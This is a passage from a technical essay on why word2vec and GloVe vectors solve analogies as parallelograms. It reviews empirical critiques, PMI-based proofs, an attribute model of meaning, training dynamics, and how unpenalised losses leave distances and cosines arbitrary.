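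Contessi, Fosci and Psaila were more critical in *Linguistic Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). They concluded that offsets cannot represent analogies at all, and that the exclusion rule often produces the right word "by chance". They generated new word pairs largely automatically and tested them on a version of Google's vectors limited to the 300,000 most frequent words. Without the rule, accuracy fell from 79% to 29% for capitals, from 81% to 11% for comparatives such as *taller*, and from 83% to 9% for animal plurals.

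Their figures confirm how much the rule matters, but their conclusion is too strong. A random guess among 300,000 words would almost never be right. Closeness explains part of the success, but their own results suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. Accuracy was 83% when both pairs were animals and 68% when both were other nouns, but only 59% for all plurals together. If they tried every combination, accuracy must have been about 43% when only one pair was an animal. A method that relied only on the closeness of *chair* and *chairs* would do equally well with any example pair, but *cats* − *cat* is evidently a better guide to *dogs* than to *chairs*.

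Contessi and colleagues also argue that *trains* − *train* and *dogs* − *dog* must point in different directions because trains and dogs are in different parts of the space. This does not follow, because two arrows can start in different places and still be equal, as on opposite sides of a parallelogram. They measured only which word the program retrieved, not whether the arrows were parallel.

More usefully, they also measured how close the program's chosen word was to the computed point. For animal plurals, the average cosine was 0.65, an angle of about 50 degrees. When people say that king − man + woman "lands near" queen, they mean that queen is nearer than the other permitted words, though it can still be far from the computed point.

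### Do people's analogies form parallelograms?

Even if word vectors formed perfect parallelograms, people might judge analogies differently. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) asked people to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were, from 1 to 7. They collected ratings for more than 5,000 comparisons and checked them against the cosines between the pairs' offsets in word2vec and GloVe.

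The cosines matched people's ratings best for relations such as *farmer* and *tractor*, which link a worker to a tool. They failed completely for synonyms, for opposites, and for pairs such as *fire* and *cold*, where the second word names a quality that the first lacks. The failure on synonyms makes sense, because two words that mean nearly the same thing, such as *car* and *auto*, should differ only slightly and in no particular direction.

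Chen and colleagues also looked for cases where people's judgments break the rules of distance, such as the rule that order makes no difference. The average rating was 4.76 when *angry* and *smile* came before *exhausted* and *run*, but 2.36 in the opposite order. This is probably because the first pair suggests a relation, which people then look for in the second. Anger puts people off smiling, much as exhaustion puts them off running. But people who see *exhausted* and *run* first may think of running as the cause of exhaustion, and smiling does not cause anger. Of 500 comparisons, 77 showed a statistically significant difference between the two orders, about three times as many as chance would produce.

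Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be very far from C. People judged "*nurse* is to *patient* as *mother* is to *baby*" and "*mother* is to *baby* as *frog* is to *tadpole*" to be good analogies, but not "*nurse* is to *patient* as *frog* is to *tadpole*". A mother both cares for her baby and is its parent, and the first analogy relies on care while the second relies on parenthood. Across 12 such triples, the two good analogies were rated 5.44 and 5.43 on average, and the bad one 2.99. The cosines between the offsets did not drop in the same way.

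Chen and colleagues designed the triples to produce violations, so the triples show that violations occur but not how common they are. In 2017 the researchers wrote that better embeddings could not solve the problem. Peterson and colleagues were more cautious in 2020, writing that a single offset cannot represent both relations between *mother* and *baby*, but that a model whose word vectors change with context might still use parallelograms.

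In Peterson and colleagues' study, ranking words by closeness to the question's third word did only slightly better than the parallelogram. When the two methods ranked an answer differently, the simpler one ranked it higher 54% of the time with word2vec and 57% with GloVe.

Liu and colleagues doubt that this advantage means much, because an average rank depends heavily on a few bad misses. Just 1% of people's answers account for half of the parallelogram's average rank. The parallelogram also placed more of people's answers in its top 33 candidates than closeness did. In addition, they found that language models' answers got slightly higher ratings than people's, but that this lead disappeared when they compared only the most common answer to each question. The difference came from people's many weaker answers, as one would expect if people recognise good analogies more reliably than they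 produce them.

Liu and colleagues then adjusted GloVe with a single transformation, trained on 123,454 analogies to make the offsets more parallel. The share of people's answers that appeared among the ten best candidates rose from 22% to 30%, and the correlation between the parallelogram's predictions and people's ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24. This is some evidence that parallel offsets capture part of what people value in an analogy. But the parallelism came from training on analogies, so it is not evidence that ordinary text produces such offsets. The experiment also does not remove the effects of order or the violations of the triangle inequality.

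### What survives of the 2013 claim

Mikolov and colleagues were right that some relations have a common direction in word vectors. The best evidence is now the comparison with shuffled pairs, which does not depend on the exclusion rule. This evidence is strong for inflection, weaker for word formation, and almost absent for the average factual relation. The vectors do not form an exact parallelogram, in which the arithmetic would end at *queen*.

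Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, as Mikolov and colleagues did in 2013, makes even a weak common direction more useful. The offsets of two inflection pairs have an average cosine of about 0.3. Fournier and colleagues' formula for the average direction implies that the mean of ten such offsets should have a cosine of about 0.49 with the offset of a new pair.

The 2013 comparisons between models are harder to defend. Skip-gram scored 55% on questions about meaning, compared with 9% for a recurrent network. Its lead may come from more regular offsets, closer neighbours or both, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

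The clearest regularities are grammatical, which also limits what they can prove about understanding. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) gives the example of the invented verb *zoop*. Anyone who has seen *try* and *trying* can produce *zooping* without knowing what it means. Word2vec can't use this shortcut, because it treats each word as a unit and has no access to its spelling. It has to learn the relation between *try* and *trying* from the words around them.

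## Why do word counts produce straight-line analogies?

Word2vec's training objective never compares one offset with another, so whatever makes *king* − *man* resemble *queen* − *woman* must come from the text. Training uses only how often words occur near each other in the text, so explanations of the analogies start from these counts.

### The table behind the vectors

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would give:

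$$\text{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose a text contains 10 million pairs of a word and a neighbour. *Apricot* is the word in 1,000 of them, and *jam* is the neighbour in 10,000. If the two words were unrelated, they would form about one pair by chance. If they form 20, their PMI is log 20, or 3.0. Words that occur together as often as chance predicts have a PMI of 0, and words that occur together less often have a negative PMI.

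Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that skip-gram, with its random words as negative examples, works towards these numbers. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, explains that the proof sets the derivative of the objective to zero, but simple counting leads to the same place. With five random words per true neighbour, the 1,000 pairs that contain *apricot* come with 5,000 random ones. *Jam* makes up a thousandth of all neighbours, so it should turn up in about five of these. The program therefore meets *apricot* with *jam* 20 times as a real pair and five times as a false one, and the best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is 20/25, or 0.8. The score that σ converts into 0.8 is log 4, which equals log 20 − log 5. In general, with $k$ random words,

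$$w\cdot c=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

The word vectors and context vectors thus represent a huge table, with a row for each word, a column for each neighbour and a shifted PMI in each cell. Writing a table as dot products between two sets of vectors is called matrix factorisation. Word2vec does this implicitly, because it never builds the table.

Word vectors cannot match the PMI table exactly. Allen notes that a table for more than 100,000 words typically needs as many dimensions as there are words, whereas word vectors have between 100 and 1,000. Many pairs of words also never occur together, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) trained word2vec on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, with settings as close to the theory as possible, and compared each vector with the one that the PMI table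 implies. The correlation between the two averaged 0.64 for the 10,000 most common words, and *king* was one of the best at 0.83. The PMI table therefore approximates the real vectors, but only roughly.

### Equal ratios become equal differences

In 2014, Pennington, Socher and Manning, who created GloVe, suggested that an analogy holds when two ratios agree for every word $x$ in the vocabulary:

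$$\frac{p(x\mid \text{king})}{p(x\mid \text{queen})}\approx\frac{p(x\mid \text{man})}{p(x\mid \text{woman})}$$

Here $p(x\mid\text{king})$ is the share of *king*'s neighbours that are $x$. Suppose *beard* makes up 12 of every 100,000 neighbours of *king*, 2 of *queen*, 30 of *man* and 5 of *woman*. The king-to-queen and man-to-woman ratios are then both 6. *Throne* is far more common near *king* and *queen* than near *man* and *woman*, but if it is as common near *king* as near *queen*, and as common near *man* as near *woman*, both of its ratios are 1.

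The raw differences for *beard* are 10 and 25, which do not match. Taking logarithms turns the equal ratios into equal differences, since log 12 − log 2 and log 30 − log 5 are both 1.79. PMI is log $p(x\mid w)$ − log $p(x)$, and the second part is the same for all four words, so it disappears when we subtract one PMI from another. The shift by log $k$ disappears as well. What remains, with $c_x$ for the context vector of $x$, is

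$$c_x\cdot(w_{\text{king}}-w_{\text{queen}})=c_x\cdot(w_{\text{man}}-w_{\text{woman}})$$

If this holds for every $x$, the difference between the two offsets is perpendicular to every context vector. There are far more context vectors than dimensions, so they normally point in enough directions that only the zero vector is perpendicular to them all. The two offsets are then equal, and the four word vectors form an exact parallelogram.

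Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) proved in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* that skip-gram vectors form a parallelogram if and only if the ratios are equal. They had to assume that the dot products match the table perfectly.

In the proof, the straight lines come from logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Because word2vec estimates probabilities with the function σ, its dot products are logarithms of ratios. If being female multiplies the frequency of *beard* among a word's neighbours by one sixth, whatever else the word means, it subtracts a fixed amount from the word's dot product with *beard*.

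But the argument doesn't explain why the ratios agree, which is the hard part. It also doesn't cover vectors with only 300 dimensions, which reproduce the table imperfectly. The rival theories are attempts to fill these gaps.

### The rival proofs

*A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (Arora et al., 2016) models how text is generated. A point representing the current subject moves randomly over a sphere, and the words most likely to appear at any moment are those whose vectors point in a direction similar to the point's. Words with similar directions therefore tend to occur together. If the word vectors are also spread evenly in all directions, the dot product of two word vectors approximates their PMI, and errors in the ratio condition have only a small effect on the analogy.

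Real vectors do not seem to meet this condition. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite experiments from 2017 that found that skip-gram's vectors are unevenly spread. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, object that Arora and colleagues use the same vector for a word and for its role as a neighbour. The PMI table would then consist of dot products within a single set of vectors. In such a table, the squared length of any combination of words is zero or more, but in PMI tables from real text some combinations have a negative squared length.

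Ethayarajh and colleagues looked instead at how often the four words occur with each other. Opposite sides of a parallelogram are equally long, so *king* must be as far from *queen* as *man* is from *woman*, and *king* as far from *man* as *queen* is from *woman*. In their theory, the squared distance between two words depends on a quantity they call co-occurrence-shifted PMI:

$$\text{csPMI}(x,y)=\text{PMI}(x,y)+\log p(x,y)=\log\big[p(x\mid y)\,p(y\mid x)\big]$$

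This measure is high when each word is likely to occur near the other, and the higher it is, the closer the two words' vectors are. The link to distance holds under three assumptions: the match with the table is perfect, the context vectors are scaled copies of the word vectors, and every word is equally likely to occur near itself. The objection about negative squared lengths applies here too.

Allen and Hospedales also pointed out that equal opposite sides are not enough to make a parallelogram. Folding a paper parallelogram along a diagonal leaves its side lengths unchanged, but opposite sides are no longer parallel. The later version of the theorem therefore requires the four words to lie in one plane. Even then, the words could form a crossed figure shaped like a bow tie, so the conditions are necessary for a parallelogram but do not guarantee one.

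Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on Wikipedia. If a relation has a constant offset, its word pairs should all have about the same csPMI. Across the 14 types of question in word2vec's original test, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more, with a correlation of −0.70. Accuracy was 95% for well-known capitals, which had the smallest variation, and 9% for currencies, which had the largest. However, these scores depend on the rule that excludes the question's own words as answers, so they partly measure how close the correct answer is to those words.

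For randomly chosen word pairs, the correlation between csPMI and squared distance had the predicted sign and a magnitude of 0.50. This supports the idea that distance in word2vec is meaningful, but csPMI accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in squared distance. The theory also implies that rarer words have longer vectors and therefore contribute more to a sum. For example, adding the vectors for *the* and *apple* should give a vector close to the one for *apple*. Ethayarajh and colleagues could not test this directly, because the sum of two word vectors does not correspond to a word with its own counts.

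### Does *king* with *woman* mean the same as *man* with *queen*?

Allen and Hospedales based their proof on paraphrase. They say that *king* paraphrases the pair {*man*, *royal*} if the words around *king* have the same frequencies as the words around *man* and *royal* when the two occur together. They showed that the PMI row of *king* then equals the sum of the rows of *man* and *royal*, apart from error terms that measure how strongly *man* and *royal* depend on each other.

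For an analogy, the requirement is that {*king*, *woman*} paraphrases {*man*, *queen*}. The two sums are then approximately equal, and moving *man* to the other side gives the familiar formula:

$$w_{\text{queen}}=w_{\text{king}}-w_{\text{man}}+w_{\text{woman}}+\text{errors}$$

Allen and Hospedales's proof improves on the earlier ones because it doesn't require the vectors to be evenly spread or the context vectors to match the word vectors, and its equation includes all the deviations instead of assuming they are zero. An earlier paraphrase theory, by Gittens and colleagues, required all words to be equally frequent, which is far from true in any language. Allen and Hospedales still assume, without proving it for word2vec, that adding two rows of the table corresponds roughly to adding two word vectors.

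Fournier and Dunbar accepted that this assumption might be good enough and tested the paraphrases instead. They used BATS, the collection of word pairs from the direct measurements of offsets. The paraphrases require certain words, such as *king* and *woman*, to occur together, but only 16% of the required combinations appeared even once within a window of five words in the Wikipedia text. Yet word2vec, trained on the same text with the same window, reached its usual accuracy on BATS.

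They then examined the combinations that did occur. They formed the 100 million possible pairs of the 10,000 most common words and ranked the pairs by how well each paraphrased one half of each analogy. The correct other half should have been near the top, but its average rank was 727,000 for one type of relation and in the millions for every other type.

Some of this failure may be due to thin data, since counting the neighbours of two words at once needs far more text than counting the neighbours of one. Allen and Hospedales's equation also still holds, because it allows for errors of any size. But an explanation of word2vec's analogies needs the errors to be small, and it can hardly depend on word combinations that never appeared in the training text. The ratio argument avoids this problem because it needs only the neighbours of one word at a time.

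### Parallel lines instead of parallelograms

The evidence may better support a weaker claim, that the offsets in an analogy are parallel but not necessarily equal in length. Ri, Lee and Verma (2023) studied when offsets are parallel in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*. They trained vectors with a simple rule that pulls words towards their neighbours and pushes them away from words that never occur near them. These vectors had a pairing consistency, which compares true offsets with shuffled ones, of 0.677, practically the same as skip-gram's 0.675. Training took 35 minutes, compared with 29 hours for skip-gram.

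Their theorem uses differences between shares of neighbours rather than ratios. For each word $x$, take its share of *prevent*'s neighbours minus its share of *preventing*'s, and do the same for *follow* and *following*. If one list of differences is a constant multiple of the other, the theorem makes the two offsets parallel, and the multiple gives the ratio of their lengths. A multiple of 1 gives a parallelogram. (The theorem also seems to need the four vectors to be scaled alike, which its statement does not mention.)

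Ri and colleagues checked this condition on Wikipedia. The lists for *prevent* and *follow* had a cosine of 0.99, so they were almost proportional. The lists for the pairs *guitar*/*string* and *church*/*altar* had a cosine of 0.0004. True analogies generally scored higher than shuffled ones, which is evidence that the regularity exists in the counts before any training.

They also looked at the 984 cases with a cosine of at least 0.9. In the 210 of these where the multiple was close to 1, the parallelogram rule found the right word 65% of the time, compared with 27% for all the analogies. So counts that come close to the ideal condition produce better parallelograms. But 984 cases are few for a set like BATS, whose 2,000 word pairs can form tens of thousands of analogies.

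### Words as lists of attributes

None of these proofs explains why the counts should be so regular. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the regularity from a simple model of meaning. A word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. In the simplest case, where both values of every attribute are equally common, the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence for words $i$ and $j$ is

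$$M(i,j)=\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}=\prod_{k}\big(1+s_k\,\alpha_i^{k}\,\alpha_j^{k}\big)$$

Here $\alpha_i^k$ is word $i$'s value for attribute $k$, and $s_k$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the attribute affects co-occurrence. The attribute contributes a factor of $1+s_k$ when two words agree on it and $1-s_k$ when they differ.

In this model, *king* and *queen* differ only in gender, as do *man* and *woman*. When we compare *king* with *queen* using any third word, the factors for all other attributes cancel, leaving a ratio that depends only on the third word's gender. Comparing *man* with *woman* leaves the same ratio. Earlier theories had to assume these equal ratios, but here they follow from the independence of the attributes.

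The logarithm of $M$ is the PMI, and it turns the product into a sum:

$$\log M(i,j)=\text{constant}+\sum_k \gamma_k\,\alpha_i^k\,\alpha_j^k,\qquad \gamma_k=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}$$

Suppose there are two attributes, royal with $\gamma=0.8$ and female with $\gamma=0.4$, and we drop the constant, which is the same for every pair of words. Vectors of the form (±√0.8, ±√0.4) then reproduce the table exactly. For example, the dot product of *king* and *queen* is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, because both are royal but they differ in gender. These vectors match the ideal picture from the start of the discussion of king and queen, except that the two coordinates now have different scales. *King* − *man* + *woman* is exactly *queen*.

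Distance in this example measures differences in meaning, weighted by how much each one affects the surrounding words. The squared distance between two words is four times the sum of the γ values of the attributes on which they differ. *King* is 1.26 from *queen* and 1.79 from *man*, because royalty affects a word's neighbours more than gender does.

It gives no support to meaningful axes, because Korchinski and colleagues' formula, like word2vec's objective, leaves the rotation of the vectors open.

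### What goes wrong without the logarithm

The same example shows why the logarithm matters. With γ values of 0.8 and 0.4, $s$ is 0.66 for royalty and 0.38 for gender. Write $r$ and $f$ for a word's two attributes, and $r'$ and $f'$ for those of another word. Multiplying out the raw ratio gives

$$M=(1+0.66\,rr')(1+0.38\,ff')=1+0.66\,rr'+0.38\,ff'+0.25\,(rf)(r'f')$$

The last term requires a new coordinate, ±√0.25 = ±0.50, whose sign is the product of the two attributes. It is positive for *queen* (royal and female) and *man* (neither), and negative for *king* and *woman*.

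| Word | Vector from log *M* | Vector from raw *M* |
|---|---|---|
| king | (0.89, −0.63) | (0.81, −0.62, −0.50) |
| man | (−0.89, −0.63) | (−0.81, −0.62, 0.50) |
| woman | (−0.89, 0.63) | (−0.81, 0.62, −0.50) |
| queen | (0.89, 0.63) | (0.81, 0.62, 0.50) |
| king − man + woman | (0.89, 0.63) | (0.81, 0.62, −1.51) |

In the right-hand column, the first two coordinates of the sum match *queen*, but the third is −1.51 instead of 0.50. The sum therefore misses *queen* by about 2.0, four times the size of the new coordinate. The closest word to the sum is *king*, at a distance of 1.6, followed by *woman*. A test that excludes the question's words would still give *queen* as the answer, so the error would not show.

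The parallelogram depends on each attribute contributing separately to a word's coordinates. If a coordinate depends on the product of royalty and gender, changing only the gender changes it by different amounts for royals and commoners. Such products can still be meaningful information, and the nonlinear layers of a deep network can compute them.

Limiting the number of dimensions can hide the problem. Factorisation splits the table into independent patterns of different strength, and vectors with few coordinates keep only the strongest. In the example, the product is the weakest pattern, so vectors that keep only the constant, royalty and gender would still form a perfect parallelogram. This becomes less reliable with more attributes, because an attribute with a strength of 0.1 is weaker than the product of royalty and gender, at 0.25, so the product gets a coordinate first. A table of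 logarithms has no product patterns, and in the model its vectors solve every analogy once they have one dimension per attribute.

### Tests on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues built both kinds of vector from a Wikipedia co-occurrence table with a 10,000-word vocabulary and tested them on word2vec's 19,544 analogy questions. The logarithmic vectors were more accurate, and their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added. Before taking logarithms, the researchers added 0.01 to every ratio, because some pairs of words never occur together and zero has no logarithm.

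The strengths of the table's patterns also varied widely, as the model predicts if some attributes matter much more than others. This counts against the theory of Arora and colleagues, which assumes that vectors are spread evenly in all directions and therefore requires equal strengths.

Real vocabularies do not contain a word for every combination of attributes, and real counts are noisy. To imitate this, Korchinski and colleagues removed words from their artificial tables and added random noise to the remaining counts. With 12 attributes there are 4,096 possible words. They kept only 15% of these, which removed about 98% of the table's cells, but the analogies still worked very well. This is because an attribute affects almost every cell in a coordinated way, while random errors mostly cancel. In a table with $n$ words, the strength of an attribute's pattern grows in proportion to $n$,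 and that of the noise only in proportion to √$n$. With enough dimensions, though, the vectors begin to reproduce the noise, and accuracy falls again. The main pattern also survived when attributes had a third, neutral value, which is needed for words like *table* that are neither male nor female.

These experiments support the mechanism but do not show that real words are lists of independent attributes. The direct measurements of offsets suggest that this description is at best partly true. Even for inflection, the cosine between two offsets averaged only about 0.3. If each offset consists of a shared part and an unrelated part specific to its word pair, a cosine of 0.3 means that the shared part makes up about 30% of the squared length. The model explains the shared part and treats the remaining 70% as noise.

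### Removing every example of a relation

Word2vec can apparently learn the relation between *king* and *queen* without sentences that mention both. In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) removed all sentences containing pairs such as *king* and *queen*, *man* and *woman*, or *actor* and *actress*. According to Korchinski and colleagues, the analogies survived.

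The attribute model explains why. With eight attributes, there are 256 words and 65,536 cells in the table. The pairs that differ only in gender occupy 256 of those cells, or 0.4%. Removing them leaves the other cells intact, including those for *king* with *man* and *queen* with *woman*, which still reflect the effect of gender on neighbouring words. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the experiment with real counts, setting the cells for all pairs of a relation to zero in the Wikipedia table. Accuracy hardly changed, except when the vectors had very many dimensions and the altered cells acted as extra noise.

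This is awkward for explanations that, like csPMI, depend on how often the two words of a pair occur together. If *king* and *queen* never occur together, their csPMI is minus infinity, and the theory would place them infinitely far apart. Its defenders could reply that the theorem applies only to vectors that reproduce the table perfectly, but real vectors never do, so the theorem would then not explain them.

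The result also casts doubt on one explanation for the poor score on currencies. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute it to how rarely the paired words occur together. A country and its currency did so a median of only 19 times in Wikipedia, compared with about 3,400 times for well-known capitals and their countries. If removing such pairs altogether does little harm to other relations, their rarity alone is unlikely to be the cause. It seems more likely that many currency names are rare words, which makes all their counts unreliable, or that they have other meanings.

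### The order in which training finds the directions

The attribute model describes the vectors after training. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) derives how they develop during training. It replaces word2vec's objective with a simpler formula that closely approximates it when all the vectors are near zero. With this formula, the whole course of training can be solved exactly. The simplified version trained in much the same way as word2vec and performed similarly on standard tasks.

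Their solution shows that training adds directions one at a time, each perpendicular to the previous ones, until the vectors have no dimensions left. In factorisation problems of this kind, a direction starts with a tiny random value and grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its strength in the table. In the example with royalty and gender, royalty is twice as strong, so it will have grown a hundredfold by the time gender has grown tenfold. So for a while, *king* and *queen* have almost the same vector, as do *man* and *woman*. At this stage, *king* − *man* + *woman* already gives the vector of *queen*, but this is also the vector of *king*. The analogy becomes informative only when training adds the gender direction.

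The directions that word2vec learns from real text don't correspond so neatly to attributes. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that each of the strongest directions represented a recognisable topic. More abstract concepts, which make it possible to complete analogies by addition, formed as training continued. This may explain why Korchinski and colleagues found that different types of analogy needed different numbers of dimensions in their Wikipedia vectors.

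### Which relations should fail?

The ratio condition also implies that some relations cannot have a constant offset, however much text the program is trained on. This is clearest for relations that link many words to one, such as cities to their state. A constant offset would require every word to be equally common near all the cities of a state, so the analogy must get worse as the cities differ more.

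Opposites fail for a different reason. The difference between *open* and *closed* may have no attribute in common with the difference between *high* and *low*, so nothing would make the ratios agree. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured an accuracy of 55% on opposites, but much of that could be because opposites tend to have similar neighbours, which puts their vectors close together. Pairing consistency, measured on synonyms and opposites together, was barely above chance, which fits the theory better.

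Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the difficulty of *open*, *closed*, *high* and *low* to each word having several senses. The counts for a word are an average over all its senses, and the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Suppose half of all mentions of *queen* in a text refer to the rock band. *Throne* then occurs about half as often near *queen* as near *king*, and *guitar* many times as often, although each occurs about equally often near *man* and *woman*. The ratios for *king* and *queen* no longer match those for *man* and *woman*, even if *queen* in its royal sense fits the analogy perfectly. Korchinski and colleagues list words with several senses, such as *bank*, among the limits of their model.

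Some relations have a regular geometry that is not a parallelogram. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that words for attributes that vary continuously, instead of having two values, lie on smooth curves or surfaces. The months form a circle because the seasons repeat, and cities form something like a map. On an evenly spaced circle, the direction of the step from one month to the next turns by 30 degrees each time. The step from *January* to *February* therefore points in the opposite direction to the step from *July* to *August*, and adding the first to *July* leads away from *August*. The relation between consecutive months is a rotation, which no constant offset can represent.

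The same paper extends the theory to hierarchies, such as the relation between *dog* and *animal*, which Korchinski and colleagues had left open.

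## Why should more layers disturb this geometry?

Training adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are. (Word2vec's loss is its objective with the sign reversed.) If two sets of vectors have the same loss, achieving that loss doesn't require any property that only one of them has. We can therefore study what extra layers could do to directions, distances and axes by finding which changes to the vectors leave the loss unchanged.

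### Stretching the vectors at no cost

Word2vec's loss depends on the vectors only through the dot products of word vectors with context vectors. Mu, Yang and Zheng (2018), in *Revisiting Skip-Gram Negative Sampling Model With Rectification*, point out that we can therefore multiply every word vector by any invertible matrix $M$, as long as we make a compensating change to the context vectors:

$$(Mw)\cdot(M^{-\top}c)=w\cdot c$$

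Here $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $M$ with rows and columns exchanged. If $M$ is a stretch, compensating means dividing each context coordinate by the factor that multiplied the corresponding word coordinate.

In the earlier example with four invented word vectors, *king* is at (1, −1), *queen* at (1, 1), *man* at (−1, −1) and *woman* at (−1, 1). If the context vector of *beard* is (0.5, −1), its dot product with *king* is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Now suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every word vector by 3 and the second by 0.3, and divide the coordinates of every context vector by the same numbers. *King* moves to (3, −0.3) and the context vector of *beard* to about (0.17, −3.33), but their dot product is still 1.5. The same is true for every other pair of word and context vectors, so the loss does not change.

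But the cosine of *king* and *queen* has risen from 0 to (9 − 0.09)/(9 + 0.09), or 0.98, and the cosine of *king* and *man* has fallen from 0 to −0.98. Swapping the two factors would have made *king* almost parallel to *man* and almost opposite to *queen*, and word2vec's loss does not favor either arrangement.

The stretch preserves the parallelogram because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. After the stretch, *king* − *man* + *woman* is still exactly *queen*, at (3, 0.3). So word2vec's loss doesn't determine the distances, just as it doesn't determine the axes.

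This also limits what the evidence on directions shows. Only exactly parallel offsets are sure to stay parallel, and real offsets are far from parallel. The same stretch turns the perpendicular offsets (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (3, 0.3) and (3, −0.3), raising their cosine from 0 to 0.98. The average cosine of 0.3 between inflection offsets therefore describes the vectors from one training run, and other vectors with the same loss would give a different figure.

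Real word vectors have too few dimensions to match the PMI table, but the loss still depends on the vectors only through their dot products. Freyaldenhoven writes the loss as a weighted fit, in which each pair of words counts in proportion to how often it occurs in training. In the earlier example, *apricot* and *jam* would count 25 times. These weights affect which dot products give the best fit.

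Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, counted how much freedom this leaves. An invertible matrix in $d$ dimensions has $d^2$ adjustable numbers. Rotations and equal scaling of all coordinates don't affect tests based on cosines, so there are $d(d+1)/2-1$ independent ways to change the test results without changing the loss. For 300-dimensional vectors, that is 45,149 out of 90,000.

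Carrington and colleagues suggest that one embedding may beat another on word tests largely because their programs happened to return different equivalent solutions. Some researchers had already exploited this freedom when factorising a word table directly. They multiplied each coordinate by a power of its pattern's strength and tuned the power until test scores were high, though every power fits the table equally well. Carrington and colleagues found that arbitrary factors, unrelated to the patterns' strengths, sometimes did even better.

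### Items that resemble only themselves

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out how severe this problem can be in recommender systems. These systems start with a table of which users chose which items, such as films, and learn a vector for each user and item so that the dot product of the two vectors predicts the user's interest in the item. The loss usually includes a penalty on large numbers, called regularisation, which discourages the model from fitting noise.

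One kind of penalty applies to the product of the two learned matrices. Any stretch of the item vectors that is undone in the user vectors therefore changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. Steck and colleagues solved this model exactly. With as many dimensions as items, one permitted stretch gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0, so each item resembles only itself. Another gives identical recommendations but makes the cosines between users the same as in the raw table, as if the model had learned nothing about them.

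Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups and learned 50-dimensional vectors. Three moderate choices of stretch produced very different patterns of similarity between the items. They showed these patterns as pictures but did not score how well each one recovered the groups, so the simulation is better evidence that the similarities are arbitrary than that this causes problems in practice.

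The alternative is to penalise the user vectors and the item vectors separately. This determines the vectors except for rotation, which doesn't affect cosines. But unique similarities can still measure meaning poorly, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best ones.

### What removes the stretch

Separate penalties work because a stretch that shrinks one set of vectors enlarges the other. Suppose four context vectors also lie at (±1, ±1). The squares of all the word and context coordinates then add up to 16. After the stretch by 3 and 0.3 they add up to about 81, while after a rotation they still add up to 16. The penalties therefore increase the loss for the stretch but leave it unchanged for any rotation.

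Mu and colleagues proved that the same remedy works for word2vec. If the loss includes equal penalties on the squared lengths of both sets of vectors, and neither set leaves a dimension unused, the only matrices $M$ that keep a solution optimal are rotations and reflections. They then trained word2vec with and without the penalty on about 128 million words of Wikipedia. On the usual analogy questions, a moderate penalty raised accuracy from 69.1% to 70.4% with 500 dimensions and from 66.2% to 68.2% with 1,000, but made no real difference with 100. These small gains may have another cause, because the penalty also shrinks the dot products, so the model fits less noise.

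Standard word2vec has no such penalty, but its training starts from small random numbers, which may have a similar effect. *Position* (2025), a paper that recommends studying simple linear networks before deep ones, shows that if two matrices enter a model only through their product and both start small enough, training leaves them approximately balanced, with about the same spread in corresponding directions. The stretched picture is badly unbalanced, with the words spread mostly along the first coordinate and the contexts along the second, so training from a small start would be unlikely to produce it. This is a plausible reason why word2vec's distances are useful even though its loss does not determine them, but the balance result is exact only for an idealised start and infinitely small training steps.

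Korchinski and colleagues used the same vectors for words and contexts, which also rules out the stretch, because there is no second set of vectors that could undo it.

Other remedies fix the vectors by convention. Carrington and colleagues require the word vectors to be white (apart from the centring), so that only rotations remain possible. To rule those out, they order the coordinates by how much the context vectors vary along them and set the signs by a rule. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) fixes as many context vectors as there are dimensions, so that researchers can compare two training runs number by number. These conventions make the axes reproducible but not interpretable, and the distances depend on the convention chosen.

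In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) accepts the proof by Steck and colleagues but blames the training method rather than the cosine. He argues that requiring a model's vectors to have length 1 removes the freedom to stretch them. This is a fair defence of models trained under that requirement, but it doesn't apply to vectors from ordinary dot-product training. Scaling those vectors to length 1 afterwards doesn't change their cosine, which already divides by length. The stretched *king* and *queen*, for example, still have a cosine of 0.98.

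### Distortions that a later layer can undo

In a deep network, the next layer's matrix can undo a linear change to the hidden state, much as the context vectors do in word2vec. The possible changes are restricted where the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which matters for the meaning of single units. But later layers can also undo nonlinear changes, which can break the parallelogram.

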